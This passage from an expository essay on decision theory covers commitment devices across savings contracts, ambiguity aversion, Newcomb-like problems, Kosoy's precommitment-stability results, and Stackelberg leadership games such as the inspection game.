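The contract in the last row is what today's self would choose if an outsider could verify the need. Without one, the best she can do is allow two levels of saving and nothing in between. (The low-need self is indifferent between the two levels, and the calculation assumes that she picks the higher.)

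Full commitment, meaning a fixed amount of saving, has a general weakness. Replacing a fixed amount k\* with a floor at k\* never hurts today's self, whatever the need turns out to be. Suppose that under the floor the later self chooses to save some larger amount k. Then

θU(y − k) + βW(k) ≥ θU(y − k\*) + βW(k\*)

Adding (1 − β)W(k) to the left side and (1 − β)W(k\*) to the right turns both sides into today's valuations. Today's self therefore gains at least (1 − β)[W(k) − W(k\*)], which is positive if β is below 1. The later self is biased only towards spending, so if she wants to save more, today's self should let her. Full commitment can be optimal only if she would almost never want to save more.

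Amador and colleagues show that, with two possible needs, fixing the amount is still optimal when β is at most the lower need divided by the higher. If the needs in the table had been 0.8 and 1.2, today's self should have fixed her saving at 50, because the needs would have differed too little for flexibility to be worth the overspending it allows.

For needs spread continuously over a bounded range, they prove that the best device always includes a minimum level of saving. A later self with need θ chooses as an unbiased person with need θ/β would. If θ/β exceeds every possible need, no real need could justify her choice, so today's self gains nothing by letting her make it. The best device gives the same bundle to every later self whose need is above a somewhat lower threshold θₚ. If θₚ lies inside the range, it satisfies θₚ = β · E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ].

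Whether a floor is all that today's self needs depends on how the needs are distributed. Let F be their distribution function and f their density. A minimum-savings rule is optimal if and only if

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never decreases for θ up to θₚ. If f is differentiable, this means that θf′(θ)/f(θ) must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β), which is −3 when β = 0.5. The density may fall as the need rises, but not too steeply. To see why, imagine forbidding a narrow band of saving levels above the floor. Some later selves move up to the top of the band, which today's self welcomes, and others move down. If the density falls steeply, enough of them move up for the gap to be worthwhile, and a plain floor is no longer best.

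Suppose the need is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8, with the other numbers as before. The threshold is 0.6 and the best floor is about 45.5. A quarter of later selves save more than the floor, and the rest save exactly the floor. The floor is at least as good as freedom by today's ranking for every need in this range, so it satisfies statewise dominance. But if an emergency that the saver had ruled out raised her need to 4, she would have done better without the floor.

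If needs have no upper limit, not binding at all can be best. Amador and colleagues report that under a Pareto distribution, where the chance of a need above θ is proportional to 1/θ^α, full flexibility is optimal whenever α is below 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, full flexibility is optimal for any α below 2.

A saver can create a floor by putting part of her wealth into an asset that she cannot sell until the second period. Real accounts often allow early withdrawal for a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov show that such penalties can be part of the best contract in this model, even though they look wasteful in advance.

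### When the probabilities are unknown

An agent's ranking can also shift when its tastes and treatment of time stay the same. Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) uses an urn to show how this can make plans inconsistent. The urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff across all possible mixtures.

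The agent may take a safe bet, which pays $45 if the ball drawn is amber or blue and $90 if it is green. Or it may take a two-stage bet, which pays $90 if the ball is green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and then bets on amber or blue to win $90. (Siniscalchi's own prizes are 1 and ½.) Judged at the start, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Two-stage bet, then blue | $60 |
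| Safe bet | $45 |
| Two-stage bet, then amber | $30 |

If the agent plans to bet on blue at the second stage, it wins on any ball that is not amber, and there are exactly 60 of those. But once it hears that the ball is not green, it switches to amber, because the urn may contain no blue balls, while the chance of amber is at least one in three.

A naive agent plans to bet on blue but later switches, ending up with a plan worth $30. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the safe bet, worth $45. An agent that can bind itself to blue gets $60. As with the student, these values are based on the agent's initial preferences, and its later self would regard being bound to blue as a loss. An agent whose preferences change in this way may also turn down free information, which a Bayesian covered by Good's theorem never has reason to do.

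We can infer what this agent expects to do from its initial preferences over whole decision problems, so Siniscalchi does not think we need to treat it as several selves. The agent would rather face the two-stage bet with only blue available than with only amber, yet it is indifferent between having only amber and having both. It must therefore expect to choose amber when both are available.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that such agents will give up something for nothing. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. All four bets have the same prize. The agent is about to learn whether "the coin lands heads" and "there is extraterrestrial life" have the same truth value.

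If they match, the heads ticket and the life ticket pay the same, so the agent is indifferent between them. If they do not match, the life ticket pays exactly when the tails ticket does. If the agent would then like the tails ticket at least as much as the heads ticket, it will like the life ticket at least as much as the heads ticket whatever it learns, even though it now prefers the heads ticket. If it would instead prefer the heads ticket on learning of a mismatch, the same argument produces a reversal between the tails ticket and the ticket against life.

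The argument assumes that the agent can rank any two bets, that its rankings are transitive, and that it ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out. It does not depend on any particular theory of how to represent unknown probabilities.

An exploiter can take advantage of the first reversal by giving the agent a heads ticket with a $1 charge. The agent may raise the charge to $2 and keep the ticket for good. Otherwise it will learn whether the propositions match and may then swap its ticket for a life ticket. It will swap, because after either piece of news it prefers the life ticket to a heads ticket with a charge. A sophisticated agent foresees this. If an extra dollar or two is too little to change its present preference for heads, it accepts the $2 charge, although it could have kept the ticket with the $1 charge by refusing every offer. Elga and Gustafsson give a similar scheme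 for naive agents.

If binding were free, the agent would avoid this pump by binding itself to refuse the swap. It would then keep the ticket with the $1 charge, which it now prefers to the one with the $2 charge. In effect, the unbound agent is already buying a commitment, since the extra dollar prevents it from getting the life ticket. But binding doesn't remove the preference reversal. After the news, the agent would still prefer the life ticket, so it will need another device for the next such offer. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is, and they acknowledge that many philosophers have objected to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

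### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended an alternative called resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it without a commitment device. A resolute agent would refuse the swap, bet on blue and write the application. Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to keep to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She suggests that if a rational agent can do this, using a device may be “needlessly roundabout”, and people would need devices only to make up for irrational irresoluteness.

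A resolute agent still counts as unbound. If it always follows the plan that was best by its original ranking, and others treat bound and unbound agents the same, binding and staying unbound are equally good by that ranking.

Strotz's analysis contains the objection that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date. When the day comes for the student to write the application, she values it at −2. If keeping her resolution matters enough to her to outweigh this, the −2 leaves out something she cares about, and her preferences have not reversed. Otherwise, she needs some other reason to act against her preferences.

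Andreou describes two reasons that defenders of resoluteness give. It may be rational not to reopen a settled question, or it may be rational to act on a way of deliberating that is beneficial overall even when a particular act is not. The second reason is more persuasive for the week of applications than for the single application, because every self does better if all of them keep to the plan than if none do. But the self on the last day already has the benefit of the earlier work, and she would still gain 2 by stopping.

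Even if resoluteness is rational, a person may not be sure that she has it. If the student thinks she will keep her resolution with probability p, the single application is worth 1 to her today with a commitment device and p without it. At p = 0.7, she should still be willing to give up as much as 0.3 today to bind herself.

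## Environments that predict the agent

The proof that a lone agent can safely decide step by step assumed that the agent affects the world only through the causal effects of its acts. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick wrote about in 1969, does not meet this condition. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box (“one-boxing”) or both (“two-boxing”). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the problem sets the principle of dominance against that of maximising expected utility.

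### Before and after the prediction

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, about bound and unbound agents alike. An agent that follows CDT learns all this before the predictor makes its forecast, and it knows that it will two-box if it stays unbound. It values its options as follows:

- bound to one box: 0.99 · 1,000,000 = $990,000
- unbound: 0.01 · 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

The agent therefore binds itself, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so. If the predictor's accuracy is q, binding is worth 1,000,000q and staying unbound is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, so binding is better whenever q is above 50.05%.

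This advantage holds only on average, so binding is not statewise dominant. If the predictor errs, the bound agent finds an empty box and gets nothing, while the unbound agent gets $1,001,000.

Suppose the agent first hears of the problem after the prediction, when nothing it does can affect the opaque box's contents. Let x be its credence that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. Whatever x is, binding itself to one box looks $1,000 worse than staying unbound, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the contract it would have paid $979,000 for earlier.

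An agent that does not know whether the prediction has already been made should sign even if there is only a small chance that it has not. If t is the agent's credence that the prediction is still to come, signing has an expected gain of 979,000t and an expected loss of 1,000(1 − t), so it is worthwhile whenever t exceeds 1/980. This assumes that the predictor will take the contract into account, since a contract it cannot detect is no better than one signed after the prediction.

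An EDT agent has no use for the contract at either time. It treats its one-boxing as strong evidence that the box is full, so it expects $990,000 from one-boxing without the contract.

### Son of CDT

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would become what writers on decision theory call “son of CDT”, which is not simply an agent that one-boxes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that self-modification does not fix Newcomb-like situations that began in the agent's past.

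For example, suppose an agent can rewrite itself once, on Tuesday, and faces two predictors, each 99% accurate and each offering the usual two boxes. One predictor examined the agent on Monday and has already either filled its opaque box or left it empty. The other will examine the agent on Wednesday. On Tuesday the agent reasons that one-boxing against Wednesday's predictor will raise its expected winnings by $979,000, while one-boxing against Monday's would lose it $1,000. It therefore rewrites itself to one-box on Wednesday's offer and two-box on Monday's.

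Monday's predictor probably foresaw this. The agent can expect $11,000 from Monday's offer and $990,000 from Wednesday's, or $1,001,000 in total. Had it bound itself on Sunday to one-box both times, it could have expected $1,980,000. By Tuesday, though, it treats the contents of Monday's box as fixed, so by its own standard no other rewrite would leave it better off. The basic inequality still holds, but only when expected value is calculated using CDT on the day of the commitment.

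CDT might recommend one-boxing without any binding if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real chooser, and cares only about the real chooser's money. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the real chooser, one-boxing costs $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1/1,001. This argument gives the agent no reason to one-box if it is sure that the predictor uses some other method, such as reading the agent's genes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* studies how far an agent's beliefs about being simulated can bring CDT into line with the policy that is best by the prior.

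### Meacham's objection

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision rule is to blame when an agent ends up with $11,000 because it could not sign a contract in time. Arntzenius and colleagues excused Eve's loss of the Garden because she could not bind herself, but Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* rejects that kind of excuse.

The excuse would protect CDT in Newcomb's problem. Advocates of one-boxing often argue that agents who follow CDT predictably end up poor. A defender of CDT can answer that these agents would have bound themselves before the prediction if they had been able to, and so would have ended up rich. A defender of EDT can give the same reply, because agents who follow EDT would also bind themselves in advance in some cases where they do badly. If defenders of every rule can use this excuse, we can no longer compare rules by how well their followers do when binding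 is impossible.

Meacham describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should always do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, given its initial probabilities. Like a resolute agent, an agent that follows this theory gains nothing by binding itself if others treat bound and unbound agents alike. However, it must sometimes act against what it now knows to be in its interest, as the next problem shows.

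### Counterfactual mugging

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With a perfect predictor, the two policies pay:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss and the prediction, the agent should bind itself to pay. Once it has seen tails, paying only costs it $100, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. An unbound agent that follows either rule therefore has an expected payoff of 0.

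The predictor resembles an insurer that covers only people it trusts to pay, and bills them at the end of the year only if they made no claim. People would want the cover in January, but those who were billed in December would rather not pay.

The step-by-step proof fails here because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An agent that has seen tails considers only the part of the sum in which paying loses money.

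How late an agent can usefully bind itself depends on its decision rule. Suppose the predictor has already examined the agent but has not yet tossed the coin. Under CDT, binding is no longer worthwhile, because a promise to pay now costs $50 on average and cannot affect the prediction. Under EDT, the promise is still worth $4,950, because making it is evidence that the predictor foresaw a payment, and binding remains worthwhile until the agent sees the coin.

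Binding is again better only on average, since the bound agent does worse on tails. The average also depends on the prior probability of heads, p. The promise has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/101.

### Fair environments

All these calculations assume a fair environment, in which the predictor responds to what the agent will do, regardless of whether a contract makes the agent do it. If R(π, m) is the expected result of following policy π by method m, then fairness means that R(π, m) = R(π, m′) for any two methods m and m′, such as signing a contract and deciding freely.

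Without fairness, no theorem can show that binding to the best policy is always at least as good as remaining unbound. Suppose every agent receives 10 whatever it does, but is fined 1 for signing a binding contract. A bound agent gets 9 and an unbound agent gets 10. Choosing a better policy does not help, because the fine is for binding itself. One such case refutes the unconditional claim, however small the fine. Stamp duty on contracts is a similar charge in some real countries. If signing instead earns a bonus of 1, binding is strictly better for every agent, so remaining unbound is not always at least as good either.

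The counterexample does not show that binding is usually unwise. In Newcomb's problem, suppose there is a probability r that the predictor empties the opaque box of anyone who has signed a contract. Binding is then worth 990,000(1 − r), while staying unbound is worth 11,000 regardless of r. A CDT agent should therefore sign unless r is above about 98.9%.

Even in a fair environment, unbound agents can do worse than bound ones. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, provided the predictor treats an agent that freely one-boxes the same as one that has signed a contract to do so. A CDT agent still gains $979,000 by binding, because under CDT it would otherwise take both boxes.

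Some philosophers accept this without thinking that CDT is mistaken. Schwarz's critique of FDT defends the standard view that an agent can be better off irrational, using blackmail as an example. If nobody threatens people who would irrationally refuse to pay, such people are better off. On this view, it may be rational to become someone who will one-box, even though one-boxing remains irrational. Someone who holds that the best policy determines the rational act will disagree about one-boxing. Both sides can accept the calculation that favours signing the contract before the prediction.

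### When an agent would have no use for binding

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked in 2025 which decision rules leave an agent with no reason to bind itself. She presented her formalism at a conference and then developed it in forum comments. Her propositions, which she posted without full proofs, all concern the second inequality, that staying unbound is no worse than binding.

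At first, she compared decision theories by checking whether they agreed with functional decision theory (FDT). But FDT requires saying what would happen if the agent's decision procedure had a different output, and she does not think anyone has made this precise. Asking whether an agent would want to precommit avoids the problem because it judges each rule by its own standard.

A precommitment game is a decision problem with an extra option at the start. The agent may precommit to some policy and make no further decisions, or it may continue unbound. The definition also pairs outcomes reached by precommitting with corresponding outcomes reached without it, which excludes cases like the fine for signing. A decision rule is precommitment-stable in a game if some policy that does not precommit is optimal by that rule, though a precommitment may be equally good.

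### EDT and XOR blackmail

Kosoy's proposition for EDT is that it is precommitment-stable in games that are formally causal. To state the condition, call a complete sequence of observations, acts and results a history, and write P_π(h) for the probability of history h when the agent follows policy π. A problem is formally causal if

P_π(h) = P_π′(h) for every history h that is compatible with both π and π′

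The condition requires that what the agent would have done in situations that never arose makes no difference to the probability of what did happen. The opaque version of Newcomb's problem meets this condition even though it includes a predictor. Every history contains either one-boxing or two-boxing, so no history is compatible with both policies, and the condition can't be violated.

The condition helps EDT because it prevents the agent's choice at a decision point from affecting the chance of reaching that point. Take two policies that differ only at one decision point. Any history that never reaches the point is compatible with both policies, and so has the same probability under both. The chance of reaching the point is therefore also the same under both. This means that the act that is best given that the agent has arrived is also best for the policy as a whole. We can then work backwards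 from the last decision, as with an ordinary Bayesian agent. Every precommitment leads to outcomes that the agent could also reach unbound, so none can do better than remaining unbound.

EDT can fail when a problem is not formally causal. In the standard example, XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. He writes a letter that asks her for $1,000 and states that either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. He sends the letter only if that statement is true.

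| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, lose 1,000,000 | letter, lose 1,000 | 10,990 |
| Refuse | letter, lose 1,000,000 | no letter, lose 0 | 10,000 |

Once the letter has come, an owner who follows EDT pays, because she can then be certain that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses she can be certain that she has them. Yet paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and because she is willing to pay, she gets a letter in 99 years out of 100. Before any letter arrives, she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse.

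If there are termites, the owner who is bound to refuse loses the same amount as the one who pays, and if there are none, the bound owner loses $1,000 less. This time, binding is at least as good in both states, not just better on average.

The problem is not formally causal because of the history in which there are no termites and no letter comes. The owner never has to choose in this history, so it is compatible with both policies, yet its probability is 0.99 if she would refuse to pay and 0 if she would pay.

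CDT needs no help here. An owner who follows it refuses the blackmailer anyway, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

### CDT and trivial games

Kosoy's first proposition about CDT was that it is precommitment-stable in “policy-bottlenecked” games, where the agent's policy affects the outcome only through the decisions it leads to. She later called this treatment problematic and replaced it with one based on causal graphs.

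In the new version, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. One variable records whether the agent precommits, and to what. Each later decision is paired with a second variable for the act actually taken. The act follows the agent's decision if the agent is unbound and the precommitment if it is bound. Kosoy calls a game trivial if the arrows from the precommitment lead only to these decisions and acts. She states that CDT is precommitment-stable in trivial games.

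In a trivial game, a contract can affect the world only through the agent's actions, and an unbound agent could take the same actions. If the agent in Newcomb's problem can sign before the prediction, there is also an arrow from the contract to the prediction, so the game is not trivial, and CDT recommends signing. If the agent can sign only after the prediction, there is no such arrow, so the game is trivial and CDT gives no reason to sign. This is also why son of CDT two-boxes against Monday's predictor.

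Triviality is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, a contract to refuse the termite blackmailer would influence his letter, but a CDT agent gains nothing by signing it because the agent would refuse anyway.

An agent may also need to bind itself to coordinate with itself. In another of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it would have been equally likely to press any of the three buttons had the coin landed the other way, it values A and B at $4/3 each, so it presses C under either CDT or EDT. It also presses C if it is nearly sure that it would have pressed C. Binding itself to press A whatever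 the coin shows would bring it $4. The agent would have no reason to abandon that plan after seeing either result, but without binding itself it can't rely on itself to follow the plan.

### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the large box contains the million before it chooses. We need to specify which choice the predictor forecasts. Suppose first that the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that finds the large box empty takes both boxes, since only the $1,000 is at stake.

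With a perfect predictor, a policy of one-boxing on seeing the million brings $1,000,000, and two-boxing brings $1,000. An unbound agent that follows CDT would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it ends up with $1,000 and should bind itself in advance to one-boxing. EDT gives no answer, because the answer would require the expected utility of seeing a full box and taking both, an event that a perfect predictor makes impossible.

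If the predictor is noisy, an agent that would two-box on seeing the million still finds the box full with probability ε. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000ε in expectation, so one-boxing is the better policy whenever ε is below 0.999. EDT now has a well-defined answer, but it is the wrong one. Having seen the million, the agent expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, so it takes both. At ε = 0.01, an agent following either rule expects $11,000 unbound and would gain $989,000 by binding itself to one-box.

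An agent that follows FDT needs no contract here. As Schwarz explains, it considers what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes, and concludes that it would probably be looking at an empty box. So it takes one box and leaves behind the $1,000 it can see.

The noise also changes which of Kosoy's conditions the problem meets. She calls a problem pseudocausal if results cannot depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. More precisely, if everything that can happen under policy π is compatible with policy π′, then every history must have the same probability under both policies.

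Without noise, an agent that would take both boxes always finds the large box empty. Its history is therefore compatible with the policy of one-boxing when the million is visible, even though that policy leads to a full box, so the problem is not pseudocausal. With noise, the two-boxing agent sometimes sees the million and takes both boxes, which is incompatible with one-boxing. The problem then becomes pseudocausal, however small ε is. Kosoy considers pseudocausality a natural condition because no real agent is completely certain which problem it faces. An agent that saw something to which it had given probability zero ought to conclude that it was facing a different problem.

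Her weaker condition is that the problem be “stable”, a property of problems that is separate from the precommitment-stability of rules. A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π\* such that every policy π whose possible histories are all compatible with π\* is also optimal. Every pseudocausal problem is stable. If all the histories possible under π are compatible with an optimal π\*, then pseudocausality gives π and π\* the same probabilities, so π is optimal too. (Kosoy's post states this implication the wrong way round, but her definitions and examples support only this direction.)

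The converse fails in another transparent version, in which the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. An agent that would one-box on seeing the large box empty always finds the million in it and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. An agent that would two-box on seeing it empty does find it empty and gets $1,000. The problem is not pseudocausal, because the result depends on a choice that the better policy never has to make. It is stable, because the worse agent's history of finding an empty box and taking both is incompatible with the better policy.

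| Problem | Formally causal | Pseudocausal | Stable | Gain to CDT from binding early | Gain to EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 99% accurate | yes | yes | yes | 979,000 | 0 |
| XOR blackmail | no | yes | yes | 0 | 990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | no | yes | yes | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Transparent, depends on choice if full | no | no | no | 999,000 | undefined |
| The same with 1% noise | no | yes | yes | 989,000 | 989,000 |
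| Transparent, depends on choice if empty | no | no | yes | 1,000,000 | undefined |

### Disambiguative decision theory

Kosoy's own rule is disambiguative decision theory. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which an agent may hold a whole set of probability distributions where a Bayesian would hold one. The agent starts with no view about which policy the predictor has foreseen. It assesses each of its own policies by the worst case over all possible forecasts, but it leaves out any history in which it would act contrary to the forecast, since a perfect predictor makes such a history contradictory. If L(h) is the loss in history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss it assigns to policy π is

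max over π′ of Σ P_π′(h) · L(h), summing only over histories h compatible with π

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works this out for several of the problems above. In counterfactual mugging, the loss is 0 for winning $10,000, 1 for paying $100, and about 0.99 for getting nothing. If the agent's policy is to pay and the predictor foresaw this, the expected loss is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. If the predictor instead foresaw a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, which contributes 0.5 · 0.99, and tails adds no loss because paying would contradict the forecast. The worst case for paying is therefore 0.5. Refusing has a worst case of about 0.99, when the predictor foresaw the refusal, so the agent pays without having bound itself.

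An agent following the rule also one-boxes in the opaque Newcomb problem and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with a predictor of adjustable accuracy, and reports that the agent picks the optimal policy.

The transparent version without noise is harder. Suppose the agent plans to one-box if it sees the million, but considers the possibility that the predictor foresaw two-boxing. The agent would then find the box empty and could not contradict the forecast, so this possibility stays in the calculation. The worst case is therefore $1,000 whichever policy the agent chooses, and the rule ranks the policies equally.

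A contract would help such an agent because the agent signs it whatever is in the box. Signing rules out a forecast that the agent would not sign, so the predictor must have foreseen the contract and filled the box. Binding is therefore strictly better than remaining unbound, and disambiguative decision theory is not precommitment-stable in this game.

With noise, an agent that faces the problem repeatedly can eventually no longer need the contract, though in a single round it is still indifferent. Over n rounds, the possibility that the predictor always foresees two-boxing remains open only if the one-boxing agent never sees the million, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01 this is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that as the number of rounds grows, one-boxing becomes the better policy and its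 average loss approaches the optimal one. The post also states a general theorem that optimal losses converge in this way for any problem that meets a condition it calls “pseudocausality”. Kosoy calls the same condition “stable”.

Kosoy also defines an idealised form of the rule that needs no repetition. Adding a constant to all losses changes what the ordinary rule recommends, because dropping a history then removes more loss. The idealised rule is the limit as this constant grows, where the agent considers only forecasts that it could never contradict.

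Her proposition is that the idealised rule is precommitment-stable in pseudocausal games. The reason is easiest to see in the underlying decision problem. If the agent's policy π could never contradict a forecast of π′, then every history possible under π′ is compatible with π. Pseudocausality then implies that π and π′ lead to the same results. The worst case the agent considers for π is therefore its expected loss when the predictor forecasts it correctly. Minimising this loss gives the best policy by the prior. If binding changes only how the agent comes to follow a policy, it cannot improve on this one.

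She says this covers more cases than the results for the other two rules. When she translates a formally causal game for EDT, or a trivial game for CDT, into her framework, the translated game is pseudocausal, and even the ordinary form of her rule is precommitment-stable there without repetition. For other pseudocausal games, she expects a similar claim about the ordinary rule to hold with repetition, but she has not stated it as a proposition.

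Kosoy points out a serious drawback of the idealised rule. In the transparent problem, it one-boxes when ε is one in a trillion but is indifferent when ε is zero. An agent that learns from experience could never collect enough data to tell these cases apart. She thinks this discontinuity makes the rule incompatible with learning, so her cleanest guarantee applies to a rule that a learning agent probably could not use.

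### Forecasts of choices that never arise

If a predictor decides whether to fill a transparent box by forecasting what the agent would do on seeing it full, the agent may never see a full box and so never make that choice. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory starts to become game theory once predictors make such counterfactual forecasts. It compares the resulting dispute to the old one about whether to pay a blackmailer, where a policy of refusing can also work without the agent ever having to refuse.

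The post proposes a rule that takes CDT's choice as its default. The agent then searches the world for processes that are probably equivalent to its own decision process, using the ordinary methods people use to judge whether two algorithms compute the same function. This avoids having to define what would follow if a piece of mathematics had come out differently. Whether the agent needs a contract then depends on what it can find out. If it has good evidence that the predictor runs a copy of its decision process, it can take that into account while unbound. If the predictor has a good track record but unknown methods, the search may find nothing, leaving the agent with CDT's choice and CDT's reason to bind itself beforehand.

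## Committing first against one opponent

The buyer in Schelling's house sale gains from his bet because the seller sees it and responds. Game theorists model such cases as leadership games, often called Stackelberg games after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, sees the commitment and plays a best reply, which maximises the follower's own expected payoff.

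The standard example has two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If they choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 4, and each earns 16. If one firm commits to producing 6 before the other chooses, the other's best reply is 3. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

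The leader cannot get this result by merely announcing that it will produce 6. If the follower produced 3, an unbound leader would cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower that foresaw this would not produce 3.

We compare the leader's payoff from committing with its payoff in the simultaneous game, where neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. The theorems below assume that unbound players would reach an equilibrium of that game.

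### When the follower has only one best reply

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, states the basic inequality for games: a player who can commit can replicate whatever it would have done without commitment. But the leader's payoff also depends on the follower, so to guarantee the same payoff, the follower must reply as it would have played in the simultaneous game.

If the follower never has more than one best reply, it is easy to prove that committing first is no worse for the leader than moving simultaneously. Let (x\*, y\*) be any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, with x\* the leader's strategy. By definition, y\* is a best reply to x\*. Since it is the only one, a leader that commits to x\* will face y\* and get its equilibrium payoff. The leader's best commitment gives it at least that payoff. This holds for every Nash equilibrium, so the leader does not need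 to know which one the players would have reached.

The two firms meet the condition because each output has exactly one best reply. The proof also requires the leader to be able to commit to x\*, which can be a random strategy.

### Committing to chance

In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, heads or tails up. The leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

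If the leader can commit only to a fixed action, commitment hurts it, because the follower plays the opposite side and the leader loses 1. If the leader can commit to tossing a fair coin, its expected payoff is 0, the same as without commitment. The guarantee that commitment does no harm therefore holds only if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action.

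The follower must know the probabilities but not how the coin lands. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomly choosing a fixed action to commit to. In the second case, the follower would see the chosen action and win every time.

Even committing to the fair coin gives up possible winnings if the opponent does not play an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent always plays heads, an unbound player who had noticed the habit would win 1 in every round.

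A random commitment can also be better than any fixed one. Conitzer illustrates this with the following game, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the simultaneous game, the leader plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The follower also plays Right whenever the probability of Down is above one half. If the leader commits to playing Down with probability 0.51, it gets 0.49 · 3 + 0.51 · 2 = 2.49 on average, and it can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 by moving that probability closer to one half.

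### The inspection game

An inspector decides whether to inspect someone who may comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting someone who complies, 10 if cheating goes undetected, and 6 if it detects cheating. A cheater gains 10 if not inspected and loses 90 if caught.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the inspector always inspects, the other side complies, so inspecting is a waste. If the inspector never inspects, the other side cheats, so inspecting would be worthwhile.

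Let p be the probability of inspection and q the probability of cheating. Both players are willing to randomise only if each is indifferent between its two actions:

- the follower is indifferent when 10(1 − p) − 90p = 0, so p = 1/10
- the inspector is indifferent when −10q = −(1 − q) − 6q, so q = 1/5

The inspector's equilibrium payoff is −10 · 1/5 = −2, and the follower's is 0.

Now suppose the inspector commits to inspecting with the same probability of 1/10. The follower is still indifferent, but if it complies, the inspector's payoff rises from −2 to −1/10. If the inspector instead commits to a probability very slightly above 1/10, the follower strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector's payoff is only slightly below −1/10.

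The inspector is no stricter than before, but the follower no longer cheats. In the simultaneous game, the follower has to cheat one time in five, because otherwise the inspector would stop inspecting. A committed inspector still inspects, even though it knows it will find nothing. It needs the binding device because an unbound inspector would not inspect a follower who always complies.

Even a commitment to inspect every time would yield a payoff of −1, which is better than −2, but it would take ten times as many inspections as are needed to secure compliance.

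### Why ties make the general case hard

At an inspection probability of exactly 1/10, complying and cheating are equally good for the follower, so the easy proof does not apply. Such a tie occurs whenever the follower randomises in equilibrium, because it randomises only between equally good actions. If the leader commits to its equilibrium strategy, the follower may choose any of the tied replies, including the worst one for the leader. If the inspector commits to 1/10 and the follower always cheats, the inspector gets −9.6.

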